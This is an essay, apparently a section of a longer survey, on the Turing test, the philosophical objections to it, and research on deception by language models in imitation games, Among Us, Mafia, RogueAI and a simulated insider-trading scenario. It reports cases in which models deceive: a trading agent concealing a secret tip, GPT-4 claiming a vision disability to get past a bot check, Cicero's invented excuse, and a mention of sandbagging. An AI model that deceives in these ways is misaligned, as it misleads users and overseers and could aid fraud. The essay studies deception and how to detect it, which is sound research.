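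By Watt's standard, Claude Opus 4.6 fails the inverted test because it catches machines that fool people. Hager and colleagues add that GPTZero is even better at detecting machines, though it has no model of other minds. This casts doubt on Watt's idea that the test reveals such a model.

The seven chatbot judges in the test Agarwal reported in October 2026 did far worse, identifying only three AI participants in 98 tests. If each test had one machine to find and two possible answers, random guessing would have identified about 49. This low count suggests that the judges answered "human" almost every time, a tendency that TuringHotel's machine judges also showed to some degree.

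### Models that look for their own kind

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, describe a version of Turing's game in which models replace people as both the judge and the target of the imitation. A model, B, questions a hidden correspondent, which is equally likely to be another copy of B or a different model, A, instructed to imitate B. Model A passes if B correctly identifies the correspondent no more than 1/2 + ε of the time, where ε is a small margin that the experimenter chooses.

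Nine models played 2,160 of these games. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged correctly 81 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 77 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 68 per cent. The other six scored between 45 and 58 per cent, close to guessing. Skill at imitation evidently does not guarantee skill at detection, since GPT-5.4 was among these six but was also the best impostor. Other models accepted it as one of their own in 91 per cent of games.

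The models' questions also differed from those of Jones and Bergen's interrogators. In 63 per cent of the transcripts that Mitropolsky and colleagues analysed, the judge asked about mathematics, science, coding or similar subjects, and in 89 per cent it asked about style, identity or behaviour typical of a particular model. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 asked Gemini whether it was exaggerating its "Claude-ness". Gemini admitted that an earlier answer had been theatrical. Claude found the admission impressive, remarked that everything fitted almost suspiciously well, and wrongly decided that it was talking to another Claude.

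Extra exchanges helped the strong judges but not the weak ones. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude judged correctly 40 per cent of the time after one exchange and 90 per cent of the time after three or more. The researchers tested only five pairings this way, but the result suggests that how much a longer conversation helps depends on how the judge uses it.

An imitator may fail simply because it has never interacted with its target. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the example of a model whose copies all share a password. It can expose any impostor that lacks the password by asking for it. In another 945 games, the researchers therefore let the imitator question a copy of the target first. This made Gemini almost indistinguishable from Claude Opus 4.6, but it made some other imitations worse. The researchers suspect that those imitators exaggerated the quirks of the one copy they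 had questioned.

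## What passing shows about intelligence

A win rate measures how often judges take a machine for a person. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) sets out roughly two further steps needed to infer intelligence from a high win rate. The first is that a machine that passes can reply sensibly to whatever a judge types. The second is that anything that can do this is intelligent, meaning able to think or reason at all. Philosophers have mostly attacked the second step. Some AI researchers also doubt the first, because judges are easily fooled.

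### Turing's case for the test

Turing's case for the test relied partly on its range. An interrogator can ask about almost any human activity, so a program with a single talent, such as chess, will soon fail. The interrogator can also ask follow-up questions. Turing compared this to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

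In Turing's example, the witness has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. The examiner proposes a winter's day, which would scan, but the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then suggests that Mr Pickwick reminds people of Christmas, which is a winter's day. The witness answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. A program that had only stored the poem and a few remarks about it would soon have run out of answers.

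Turing also argued from how people judge one another. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so anyone who rejects behaviour as evidence of thinking can be sure only of their own mind. Turing noted that people avoid this by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most critics to accept the test rather than doubt that other people think.

Shieber (2004) compares the test to measuring length. We find out whether something is a metre long by holding it against an object that we take to be a metre long. The method works if the comparison covers the relevant property, and critics deny that typed conversation does so for intelligence. Shieber's later paper illustrates the disagreement with two examples. Opponents of the test think intelligence is like a cold, which a boy can fake by coughing because the illness is the germ. Supporters think it is like fluency in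 Italian, which he can't fake through an hour of perfect conversation because speaking that well is what fluency is.

### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines that he knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching one batch with another. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers so good that they think a Chinese speaker is inside. He would pass a Turing test in Chinese without understanding a word, and he argues that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing he lacks.

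The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes a narrow conclusion from a broad one. The narrow conclusion is that the Turing test is inadequate, because a program can make a computer seem to understand when it doesn't. The broad conclusion is that minds are products of biology, not computer programs.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists six standard replies to Searle's argument. According to the systems reply, the man in the room is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. This may not refute the reply, since the whole process could understand Chinese without the man noticing. The other minds reply, which resembles Turing's argument, is that if good answers don't show understanding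 in the room, they don't show it in other people either.

Searle's objection would apply even to a machine that passed every day for a lifetime, so no experiment with language models can support or refute it. Shieber calls the objection's central assumption "an article of faith that is too woolly to argue against" and focuses on a more modest objection.

### Block's machine of stored answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argues that some ways of producing good answers involve no thought, and he describes a machine that uses one of them. He still allows that a computer might think.

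Block imagines a machine whose programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To keep the personality consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine would pass any test of up to an hour, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its answers belongs to the programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

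Block knew that the list would be impossibly long. He took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences could then go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that this doesn't matter, because one conceivable machine that can answer sensibly without being intelligent is enough to refute the definition of intelligence as the capacity to answer sensibly.

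### Shieber's reply

Shieber accepts Block's logic but argues that it makes no practical difference. He borrows the interactive proof from computer science. In such a proof, one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions, with a small and known chance of error.

Suppose Peter claims that two large networks have different structures, and Victoria cannot check this herself. She secretly picks one, redraws it with the points rearranged and asks him which one she picked. He can work it out if the structures differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so 20 correct answers practically prove his claim.

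Shieber applies similar reasoning to conversation. A machine might pass once by luck, as monkeys at typewriters might. But suppose a judge picks k lines of questioning at random from all possible ones, and the machine deals sensibly with more than three quarters of them. The probability that this happens with a machine that can handle no more than half of all possible lines of questioning is below

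e^(−k/16).

The formula gives a cautious upper limit on this probability of about one in 500 for 100 samples and one in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The exact probability for 100 samples is less than one in three million. A good score on the questions the judge asked is therefore strong evidence about the ones the judge did not ask.

A machine can easily store answers to 100 known questions, but the number of question sequences it might face multiplies with every exchange. Suppose the judge can choose among only 1,000 questions each time. The second answer has to fit both questions, so the machine needs a separate entry for each of the million possible pairs.

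| Exchange | Stored answers needed for that exchange |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 |
| 2nd | 1,000,000 |
| 4th | 10¹² |
| 10th | 10³⁰ |
| 67th | 10²⁰¹ |

Halving these numbers, because the machine has to cover only half the possibilities, hardly helps.

Shieber then estimates how much any machine could store. If every region of space about 10⁻³⁵ metres across could hold one bit (a single yes-or-no choice), the observable universe would hold fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits. The table in the example would exceed that limit at the 67th exchange. Real questions are less restricted than those in the example. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each extra character about doubles the number of likely messages. A table that filled the universe would therefore be too small to cover all the likely messages of about 670 characters, which take less than a minute to speak.

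A store of that size would also be too slow, because no signal travels faster than light. Given this limit, Shieber calculates in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) that the best possible table would last about 27 seconds in a Turing Test. A table with a radius of a mile and a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds, or about 94 characters.

At 16 bits each, the 405 billion parameters of LLaMa-3.1-405B hold about 6.5 trillion bits. By the same arithmetic, a lookup table of that size could cover only about 43 characters of questioning, or eight or nine words. LLaMa therefore can't be looking up whole conversations in a five-minute game. It must use what it has learnt in some more general way, so that the same stored information serves many different conversations.

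Passing shows less than it may seem to, because judges don't pick questions at random from everything they could ask. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, most judges made small talk, which a machine of limited range might manage. Block anticipated this and suggested combining a modest lookup table with tricks like ELIZA's. Such a machine would only have to do as well as people, who get bored and ramble. Shieber's argument depends on judges making full use of their freedom to change the subject.

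Block also described a computer that imitates a person by calculating the motion of every particle in the person's body. It needs no gigantic table, so Shieber's arithmetic doesn't apply to it. Block thought this machine unintelligent too, but that is much less obvious than for the table. Shieber reports that Block later withdrew a similar claim, about a machine that works from a theory of someone's psychology, as going too far. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and leaves open whether some other objection defeats the test.

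### French and human experience

The psychologist Robert French agreed with Turing that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but objected that only human intelligence could pass. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) illustrates this with a story about an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passes can certainly fly, but helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fail.

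French thought that an interrogator could always expose a machine by asking about unconscious associations. For example, the interrogator could ask whether "Flugblogs" is a plausible name for a breakfast cereal, whether "Flugly" would suit a teddy bear or a glamorous film star, or how good dry leaves are as a hiding place, from 0 to 10. People from one culture tend to give similar answers because they share a language and a lifetime of similar experiences. The interrogator would put 50 to 100 such questions to a sample of people beforehand, then identify as human the witness whose ratings came closer to theirs. In French's view, even a person born with eyes on the knees would fail, because bicycles, long trousers and crowded corridors would have different associations for that person. He concluded that a machine would have to experience the world as people do to pass.

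Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer without a body could answer such questions using statistics about which words occur together in text. French and Labiouse, in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tested his method on comparisons of lawyers to other things. People rated lawyers most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. Turney's program rated them most like computers, cats and telephones, and rated slimeballs and bastards among the least similar.

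French had the stronger argument in that exchange, but language models learn much more from text than which words appear together. They have now passed three-party tests without any physical experience, such as riding a bicycle, which is strong evidence against French's prediction as he first stated it. He could still reply that Jones and Bergen's interrogators had neither a list of 100 ratings to compare nor time to use one. In a later paper, *Peeking behind the screen*, he made his claim about a rigorously conducted test. Researchers could settle the question by giving his rating questions to a current model with a persona prompt.

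### Fallible judges and hidden talents

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford urged AI researchers to abandon the test. They argue that when a judge finds no difference, either the machine is intelligent or the judge didn't ask the right questions. To tell which, we would have to decide what the right questions are, a debate the test was supposed to avoid. Judges' expectations also change. Some early users found ELIZA quite human, but in the Loebner contest any resemblance to ELIZA immediately showed judges that a program was a machine.

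A control such as ELIZA reduces this problem but can't remove it, because judges who reliably reject ELIZA may still miss reasoning failures they never thought to look for.

The other complaint is that the test rewards concealment. A machine with superhuman abilities has to hide them to pass, and Hayes and Ford write that the result would be "an artificial con artist". They also draw a comparison with flight, where early inventors gave their machines beaks and feathered wings and made rapid progress only after they stopped copying birds.

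That is a good reason not to make passing the aim of AI research, but a weaker reason to deny that a successful impostor is intelligent, since a con artist needs to think. Before introducing his lookup machine, Block himself remarks that anything able to pretend perfectly to be intelligent would apparently have to be intelligent.

Hayes and Ford also objected that the game cannot measure partial progress. Win rates have largely solved this problem, though they measure progress in seeming human.

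### A test of humanlikeness

Bergen now describes the test in much the same terms. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness". He thinks raw brainpower is no longer the issue, because AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people. Jones and Bergen suggest Turing may have seen intelligence as the main obstacle to seeming human. Now that machines excel at logic and arithmetic, other differences stand out, and a witness who doesn't know something seems more human.

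GPT-4.5's results support this reading. Its win rate doubled when it played a teenager with little general knowledge, although its intelligence can't have doubled. Block's distinction between a capacity and a disposition helps explain the change. The model could already converse that way, but it did so only when the instructions described the character. A low score therefore doesn't show a lack of intelligence, and much of the difference between two scores may come from conversational style.

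A witness probably has to hold a coherent conversation to have a good chance of passing, and style often decides between two witnesses who can both do so. Jones and Bergen make a stronger claim, that a machine could not pass by superficial tricks alone, because in a three-party test it has to seem more human than a real person. But even ELIZA sometimes managed that. A pass is therefore good evidence of competence in everyday conversation, which earlier programs lacked, and weak evidence of anything the judges did not test.

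### Short chats with untrained judges

Defenders of a stricter test can reply that these experiments have little bearing on Turing's argument, because he did not have a few minutes of small talk in mind. He mentioned five minutes of questioning as part of a forecast, and he thought that success with no questions barred was at least a century away. Temtsin and colleagues, whose own test had no time limit, took a similar view of earlier experiments.

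The complaint about untrained judges is the weaker part of this reply, because Turing wanted jurors who were not experts on machines. But he did expect them to ask searching questions. The examiner in the sonnet dialogue speaks only four times, about as often as a typical interrogator in the five-minute games, but uses each answer to make the next question harder. Few interrogators in those games asked about knowledge or reasoning. Extending the chats to 15 minutes did not make the questions more demanding.

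Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology as judges and paying them for correct answers. If such judges questioned witnesses as Turing's examiner does and still couldn't identify the machine, the result would support Turing's argument much better than current results do. If they did identify it, they would still need to show that a failure of understanding gave it away, not just an odd turn of phrase.

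### More participants, or a game

Adding people to the conversation does not change the main philosophical objections. Searle could follow rules for a group chat as easily as for a private one. Block's table would have to be larger, since the next message might come from anyone, but it was already impossible to build for a private conversation. With 1,000 possible messages per person, the table would exceed Shieber's estimate of the universe's capacity at the 67th message for one person and at the 55th for five.

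Extra judges may provide less evidence than they seem to. Shieber gives a six-line program that works like Block's chess player. It passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, so the judges have an intelligent conversation with each other. Everyone would notice such copying in a shared chat. Shieber also points out that someone who only watches a conversation can't be sure that the participants didn't arrange it in advance. Group members who ask no questions are partly in that position.

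A group adds a test of social skill, such as knowing when to speak and whom to support. Jones and Bergen suspect that people now see social intelligence as the hardest human quality for a machine to imitate. A group test is therefore a harder test of humanlikeness than a private chat, and a machine that did well would have shown abilities that the chat doesn't require.

A game changes the evidence more, because its result doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Cicero's place in the top tenth of its Diplomacy league would show skill at negotiation and planning even if every opponent had known that it was a machine. Games therefore avoid the problem of fallible judges that Hayes and Ford raised, but they lack the wide range of topics that Turing relied on. Because a game's rules are fixed, designers can build a separate system for the hard part, as they did for Cicero and for GRAIL in Avalon.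 A machine that learnt unfamiliar games from the other players' explanations and then won them would be better evidence of general intelligence.

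## What these tests can and cannot show about deception

When GPT-4.5 plays a 19-year-old and an interrogator believes it, the interrogator ends up with a false belief. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough to call the model deceptive, partly because they define deception differently.

### Two definitions

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth. They leave open whether an AI system has beliefs or goals of its own. They argue that, for managing risk, it is enough to ask whether the same behaviour would count as deceptive in a human. GPT-4.5 deceived its interrogators by this definition, since it regularly misled them to win the game.

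A stricter definition, from Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, also requires intent. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) illustrate it with a war game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. One player, who is strong nine times out of ten and otherwise weak, chooses whether to defend or retreat. The opponent sees that choice but not the player's strength, and wants to attack only a weak player. The first player scores two points for avoiding an attack and one for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

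A weak player that retreats gives itself away, so the opponent attacks and the player scores one. If it defends instead, the opponent takes it for a strong player and holds back, and it scores two. This bluff is deception under the strict definition because it meets three conditions:

1. The player intentionally causes the opponent's decision not to attack.
2. The opponent falsely believes that the player is strong.
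3. The player does not believe this.

Ward and colleagues define belief and intent by behaviour, so the definitions can apply to a machine. The opponent believes the player is strong if it acts as it would after seeing proof of strength, and would act differently after seeing proof of weakness. The player, which bluffs by defending, intends to prevent the attack if it would retreat instead were the opponent sure not to attack anyway. It would retreat in that case, because retreating would score three points and defending only two.

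To apply this definition to a chatbot, researchers have to change what the listener knows or what is at stake, and see whether the chatbot's answer changes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) recommends similar experiments for separating strategic deception from habit. It describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is the better explanation.

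*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) defines a lie as an intentional false statement, and deception as any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead for some advantage. A player who changes the subject with a true remark may therefore deceive without lying.

### Four claims about a model

A test result might support any of four claims:

- The model can pass as human when told to.
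- It can hide its role in a game.
- It would deceive without being told to.
- It represents the truth internally while saying something else.

Passing as human and hiding a role are abilities, while deceiving without being told to is a tendency. A model could have both abilities and never use them unless asked. A lie differs from a mistake in that the model represents the truth but says something else. A model that has absorbed a common misconception from its training text is therefore not lying when it repeats it.

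Two-party and three-party tests give direct evidence that a model can pass as human when told to. Because the prompts told the models to convince the interrogator, the tests give no evidence of what a model would do without that instruction.

Group tests measure the same ability under harder conditions. In the Turing Game and DoppelBot, people usually identified the machines. Experiments on people who weren't warned that machines might be present show less about deception, because they already assumed everyone was human.

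Games with human players have so far produced little evidence about how well models hide a role. The model in Eckhaus and colleagues' Mafia games was probably in the mafia only about five times, and GRAIL always played on the Good side in Avalon. Games played only by models have produced far more evidence, but only about how well models fool other models, some of which are poor judges.

Cicero, the Diplomacy program, comes closest to deceiving without being told to, since Meta had tried to make it honest. Park and colleagues report that when it once went offline for ten minutes and another player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Nobody had told it to say this, and the rules of Diplomacy don't call for it. But Cicero's language model had learned from messages people wrote during games, and people do explain absences this way, so it may have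 produced a typical reply without regard to what the other player would believe.

None of these formats shows by itself that a model represents the truth while saying something else. Showing that requires a record of what the model had been told or an examination of its internal workings.

### Lies that somebody ordered

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that a deceptive answer does not show where the deception came from. It makes a comparison with a person who reads out a misleading script and may deceive the audience, though the strategy belongs to whoever wrote the script. The paper tests this point on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

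In the experiment, the model plays Alpha, an automated trading system that has traded on a secret tip about a merger. Somebody then asks whether it received non-public information before the announcement. Shkolnikov measured how strongly the model favoured each answer before the software selected one. One version of the prompt gave Alpha a reason to conceal the tip, because it had to protect its gains and would forfeit them by reporting truthfully. Another version also supplied the tactic of describing the trade as the result of public analysis.

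Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The models could have worked out a tactic on their own if they had time to think, so Shkolnikov also let them reason first and measured their preference just before they settled on an answer in their reasoning. Adding the tactic then raised the preference by 36 points in Gemma and 29 in Qwen.

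Jones and Bergen's plain prompt also gave GPT-4.5 only a goal, and adding a persona doubled its win rate. Their numbers can't be compared with Shkolnikov's, because they measured success and he measured preference. But in both experiments, the person who wrote the prompt supplied much of the deceptive strategy.

### Players who expect lies

Everyone who plays Mafia has agreed to be lied to, and an interrogator in a Turing test knows that one of the witnesses is pretending. Smith and colleagues compare a model playing one of these roles to an actor, who says false things to an audience that knows they are fiction. They think it is unclear whether such role-play involves any intent to deceive.

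Smith and colleagues found signs that models treat some tests of honesty as fiction. One prompt, from the MASK benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There may have been a breach, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its answer by describing its own "ramrod straight" posture, then assured the President that everything was safe. MASK would score this answer as dishonest, but it reads like a scene from a thriller. When asked what job the author of such prompts probably had, Gemini often suggested AI safety researcher.

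The players' consent removes most of the moral objection to a lie and makes the model's intent harder to judge, but it does not make the lie less skilful. An interrogator who expects a trick and still mistakes the machine for the human is just as wrong as one who expected no trick.

### Mistakes that the machine did not cause

An interrogator who decides by coin toss in a three-party test will take the machine for the human half the time without being deceived. Real interrogators also make their own mistakes. For example, some took ELIZA for a human because they thought it was too rude to be an AI.

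A win rate includes some interrogator errors that have little to do with the machine's skill. The rise in GPT-4.5's win rate with the persona prompt is better evidence of skill, because the interrogators were equally prone to such errors with both prompts.

### Winning without lying well

In the video game Among Us, the crew of a spaceship carry out tasks while impostors among them pretend to work and kill the others. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso built a text version for language models with five crewmates and two impostors. When a player reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors hold three rounds of discussion and vote somebody out. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or removing both impostors, while impostors win by outnumbering the crewmates or lasting until the game ends after 50 steps.

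The prompts gave the rules but no examples of deception, so each impostor had to work out for itself that misleading people would help. One, played by Llama 3.3, called an emergency meeting soon after killing a crewmate. It wrote in its private reasoning that the meeting would shift attention to other players.

Eighteen models played 2,054 games. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso gave each a "Deception Elo", based on the rating system used in chess. An impostor's expected chance of winning is

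E = 1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400)),

where R is the impostor's rating and C is the average rating of the crewmates. After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1,600 who faces crewmates averaging 1,500 has an expected chance of 64 per cent, so it gains about 12 points for winning and loses about 20 for losing.

Models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, had much higher ratings as impostors than other models but were no better at catching impostors. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that progress in AI was improving models' ability to deceive more than their ability to detect deception.

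However, the formula does not include what the impostor said, so a player who talks its way out of an accusation gains no more than one whose partner did all the work. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) checked whether such ratings measure deception, using 21 model families and more than 8,700 games. The software asked players for their beliefs at fixed points in each meeting, so deception and detection could be scored separately from winning.

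Crewmates' ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with their skill at detection, where 1 would be a perfect match. Impostors' ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with deception and 0.47 with a measure of survival. These results do not support reading an impostor's rating as a measure of how well it deceives. Mirakhor goes a little too far, though, in concluding that ratings based on wins miss deception entirely, because with about 20 models the true correlation with deception could plausibly be as high as 0.6.

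*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed the talk in 1,100 games of Among Us and found that impostors mostly equivocated and seldom told outright lies. They equivocated more under social pressure, but it rarely helped them win.

Chance also affects who wins. In Mini-Mafia, Costa and Vicente found that the mafioso won 41 per cent of the time when speaking last, compared with 35 per cent overall. Players called Bob won about two percentage points more often than players called Diana.

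### Why instructed deception still matters

Cameron Jones has described the Turing test as a game about lying, and models that win it evidently have a skill a swindler could use. A swindler can write a persona prompt as easily as a researcher can. Park and colleagues list election tampering and fraud tailored to each victim among the risks. They also cite a case in which GPT-4 claimed to have a vision disability to persuade a person to get it past a check meant to keep out bots. Such a trick does the victim no less harm when the idea came from someone's instructions. Shkolnikov accepts this point, remarking that even old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers.

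In fraud, a model's ability to deceive matters most, because the criminal supplies the intent. A five-minute test is only a rough guide to that ability. Fraud victims usually have no warning that they may be talking to a machine, which makes them easier to deceive, but the fraudster also has to get them to hand over money, which takes more than seeming human.

The argument does not apply to the worry that a model will deceive its own developers. Nobody has told the model to lie in that case, so the danger depends on its tendency to deceive as well as its ability to.

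### Why a failure does not show inability

A researcher who tested GPT-4.5 only with the plain prompt might have concluded that it could not pass as human. A failed test shows only that one combination of model, prompt and judges did not work, and nobody can try every prompt.

A model may also fail because it does not use an ability it has. Developers train assistants to be honest, and Smith and colleagues note that researchers have found it difficult to make the usual assistant persona deceive. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also mention the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

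Software settings can also keep a possible answer from ever appearing. A language model scores every possible next word, and the software then picks one, often partly at random and after discarding the least likely. Shkolnikov showed Gemma and Qwen factual records and asked yes-or-no questions about them. The false answer survived this filtering in 123 of 480 cases with Gemma and 31 of 480 with Qwen. In the other cases, the models could not have given it under those settings, however often they were asked. Where it did survive, about one answer in five was false, including some from a model that had scored the truth higher. Testers therefore can't conclude from a single false answer that a model scored it above the truth, or from a run of true ones that it couldn't have given a false one.

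### RogueAI

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) is a detective game in which the player already knows that both suspects are AI systems and has to decide which one is guilty. The player can ask each suspect up to four questions and then shuts one of them off. Both suspects run on GPT-4.1, and neither sees the other's conversation. The innocent one has instructions always to tell the truth. The guilty one may lie but does not have to, and its prompt includes a warning that lying carries risks.

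Visitors to an Italian science festival finished 415 games in three days and found the guilty suspect in 56.6 per cent of them. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the margin of error puts the players' success rate between about 52 and 61 per cent, so they did slightly better than chance. Asking more questions did not clearly help. Players who accused a suspect outright were right in 51 per cent of games, compared with 60 per cent for players who did not, though that difference could be due to chance.

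A simple statistical classifier picked the guilty suspect 75.6 per cent of the time in games it had not been trained on. It used only the length of the answers and the number of hedging words, question marks and ellipses. The guilty suspect gave slightly shorter answers, hedged more and used three times as many question marks, often to turn a question back on the detective. Candussio and colleagues conclude that deception was reliably detectable in the suspect's style, while the players were concentrating on its story.

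But the trace may come from the prompts. In a scenario about an offensive email, the guilty suspect was told to divert the conversation if the detective asked how it had sent the message. In another, about stolen bank passwords, it was told to divert the conversation "without directly lying" if asked where it had been. Answering with a question is an obvious way to do that. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise a model that was told to be evasive, and a model that lied without such instructions might behave differently. The classifier had also trained on hundreds of games with known answers, while the players had no training.

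RogueAI includes an honest suspect in every game for comparison, and it permits the model to lie rather than ordering it to, which leaves the model more choice. But the guilty suspect's prompt assigns it that role, tells it that its survival depends on the detective, and suggests ways to mislead. The results therefore measure how well a model hides a role and provide little evidence about whether it would deceive unprompted.

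### Signs of lying inside a model

Because a transcript cannot show what a model represents internally, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also examined the activations of Phi-4, a Microsoft model. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to produce a score. Researchers set the weights using examples, so that dishonest text scores higher than honest text.

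Researchers trained probes at layer 20 of Phi-4's 40 layers on several datasets. In one, the model answered factual questions after being told to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They then tested whether the probes could also detect dishonesty in Among Us.

Each result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. One probe, trained without data from the game, reached 0.98 on what players said in meetings, even without their private reasoning. It reached only 0.65 on all actions, but most of those were moves such as walking to another room.

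The signs carried over, at least from one kind of pretence to another, but it is less clear what they indicate. Almost all the examples labelled deceptive in these games came from impostors, so a probe that detected only impostors would have scored nearly as well as one that detected lies. The probes also failed on a set of true and false answers to factual questions when there was no instruction to be dishonest. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the model was still trying to answer truthfully there. If so, the probes respond to a dishonest role or aim rather than to falsehood itself.

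*Telling FIBS* (2026) offers a way to distinguish false statements from statements made by impostors. It collects 1,616 Among Us statements of each of four kinds: true and false statements by impostors and by crewmates. A language model judged whether each statement was false given what the player knew, and the researchers kept only the statements it judged the same way twice. A probe that detects lies should flag false statements from either side but not an impostor's true ones.

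Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also found features inside another model, Llama 3.3, that were associated with honesty or deception, and tried adjusting them to make impostors lie less. Small adjustments changed nothing and large ones made the model hallucinate, which suggests that features that reveal deception do not necessarily control it.

### From games to other settings

Even a probe that worked everywhere would not show that models which deceive in games also deceive elsewhere. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso say their game measures the capability to deceive, not the willingness. Impostors need to deceive to win, and most models were probably trained on text about Among Us.

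Researchers could find out whether deceptive play predicts deception elsewhere by testing many models in a game and again in ordinary work, for example by checking whether they report their own mistakes. If the same models were the most deceptive both times, the game would be a useful warning. Mirakhor's results suggest that such a study should measure deception directly rather than rely on wins.

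Shkolnikov's trading experiment gives some reason to doubt that results from games will carry over easily to other settings. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Alpha's manager did not already know about it than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The intent-based definition calls for this kind of evidence, because concealment can mislead only somebody who does not know the truth. But the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was phrased positively, and only 8 and 1 when it was phrased negatively. If rephrasing a question matters that much, a party game may be a poor guide to what the same model would write in a business report.

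Candussio and colleagues cite 2025 work by Taylor and Bergen as having documented unprompted deception by capable models outside such games.

### A false statement in Mafia

Some studies of Mafia treat everything a guilty player says as deceptive. Kao and colleagues define all the mafia's messages as lies, and Costa and Vicente suggest using the mafioso's claims as ready-made examples of deception. One of Costa and Vicente's own games, which ended with the villager voting against an honest detective, shows the problem with this approach.

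Bob is the mafioso, Diana is the detective, and Alice is the villager. Charlie has died in the night. Bob calls the death terrible and suggests finding out "who was acting odd before the death". When Diana accuses him, he says he hardly spoke to Charlie, announces that he is voting for her, and then does so.

Bob misleads Alice and wins, but he never says he is innocent. His hint about odd behaviour is misleading, since nobody had spoken before Charlie died, but it makes no definite claim. His statement about his vote is true. Alice makes the remark least consistent with what followed when she says she is leaning towards believing Diana, then votes against her. Alice had no reason to lie, so this looks more like an error than a lie.

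Suppose Bob had said "I'm a villager". The statement would be false, but we would need more evidence to show that it was a lie and that the lie was strategic.

| Record | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| The role that the game gave Bob | Taking a true statement for a false one |
| Everything in Bob's prompt and memory when he spoke | Taking confusion for a lie |
| The model's scores for "villager" and "mafioso" before the software chose | Taking a random selection for a preference |
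| A replay in which Bob really is a villager | Taking a stock phrase for a strategy |
| A replay in which Alice already knows Bob's role | Taking a habit for an attempt to mislead |

Apparent deception may be confusion. In one test by Kao and colleagues, a mafia player called Finley mistook the night-time choice of a victim for the daytime vote, because the prompts used similar words for both. A player that has lost track of the phase might also lose track of its role.

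Some statements cannot be checked even with complete records. If Bob later says that he secretly suspected Diana from the start, there may be no fact to compare this with. Shkolnikov told two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When the models were then asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten options. Every run was identical up to that question, so none could have contained its own particular choice. When the prompt stated which option was the secret choice, both models reported it correctly in all 160 trials. Researchers can therefore call a statement false if it contradicts a role written in the prompt, but they cannot use an unrecorded plan in the same way.

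### Controls for a stronger test

A stronger test needs an honest condition, in which the same model plays the same game with nothing to hide. The two prompts should differ only in the facts of the role. If only one prompt tells the model to be evasive, as in RogueAI, the comparison will also measure evasiveness. The honest condition also shows how often the model says false things by accident.

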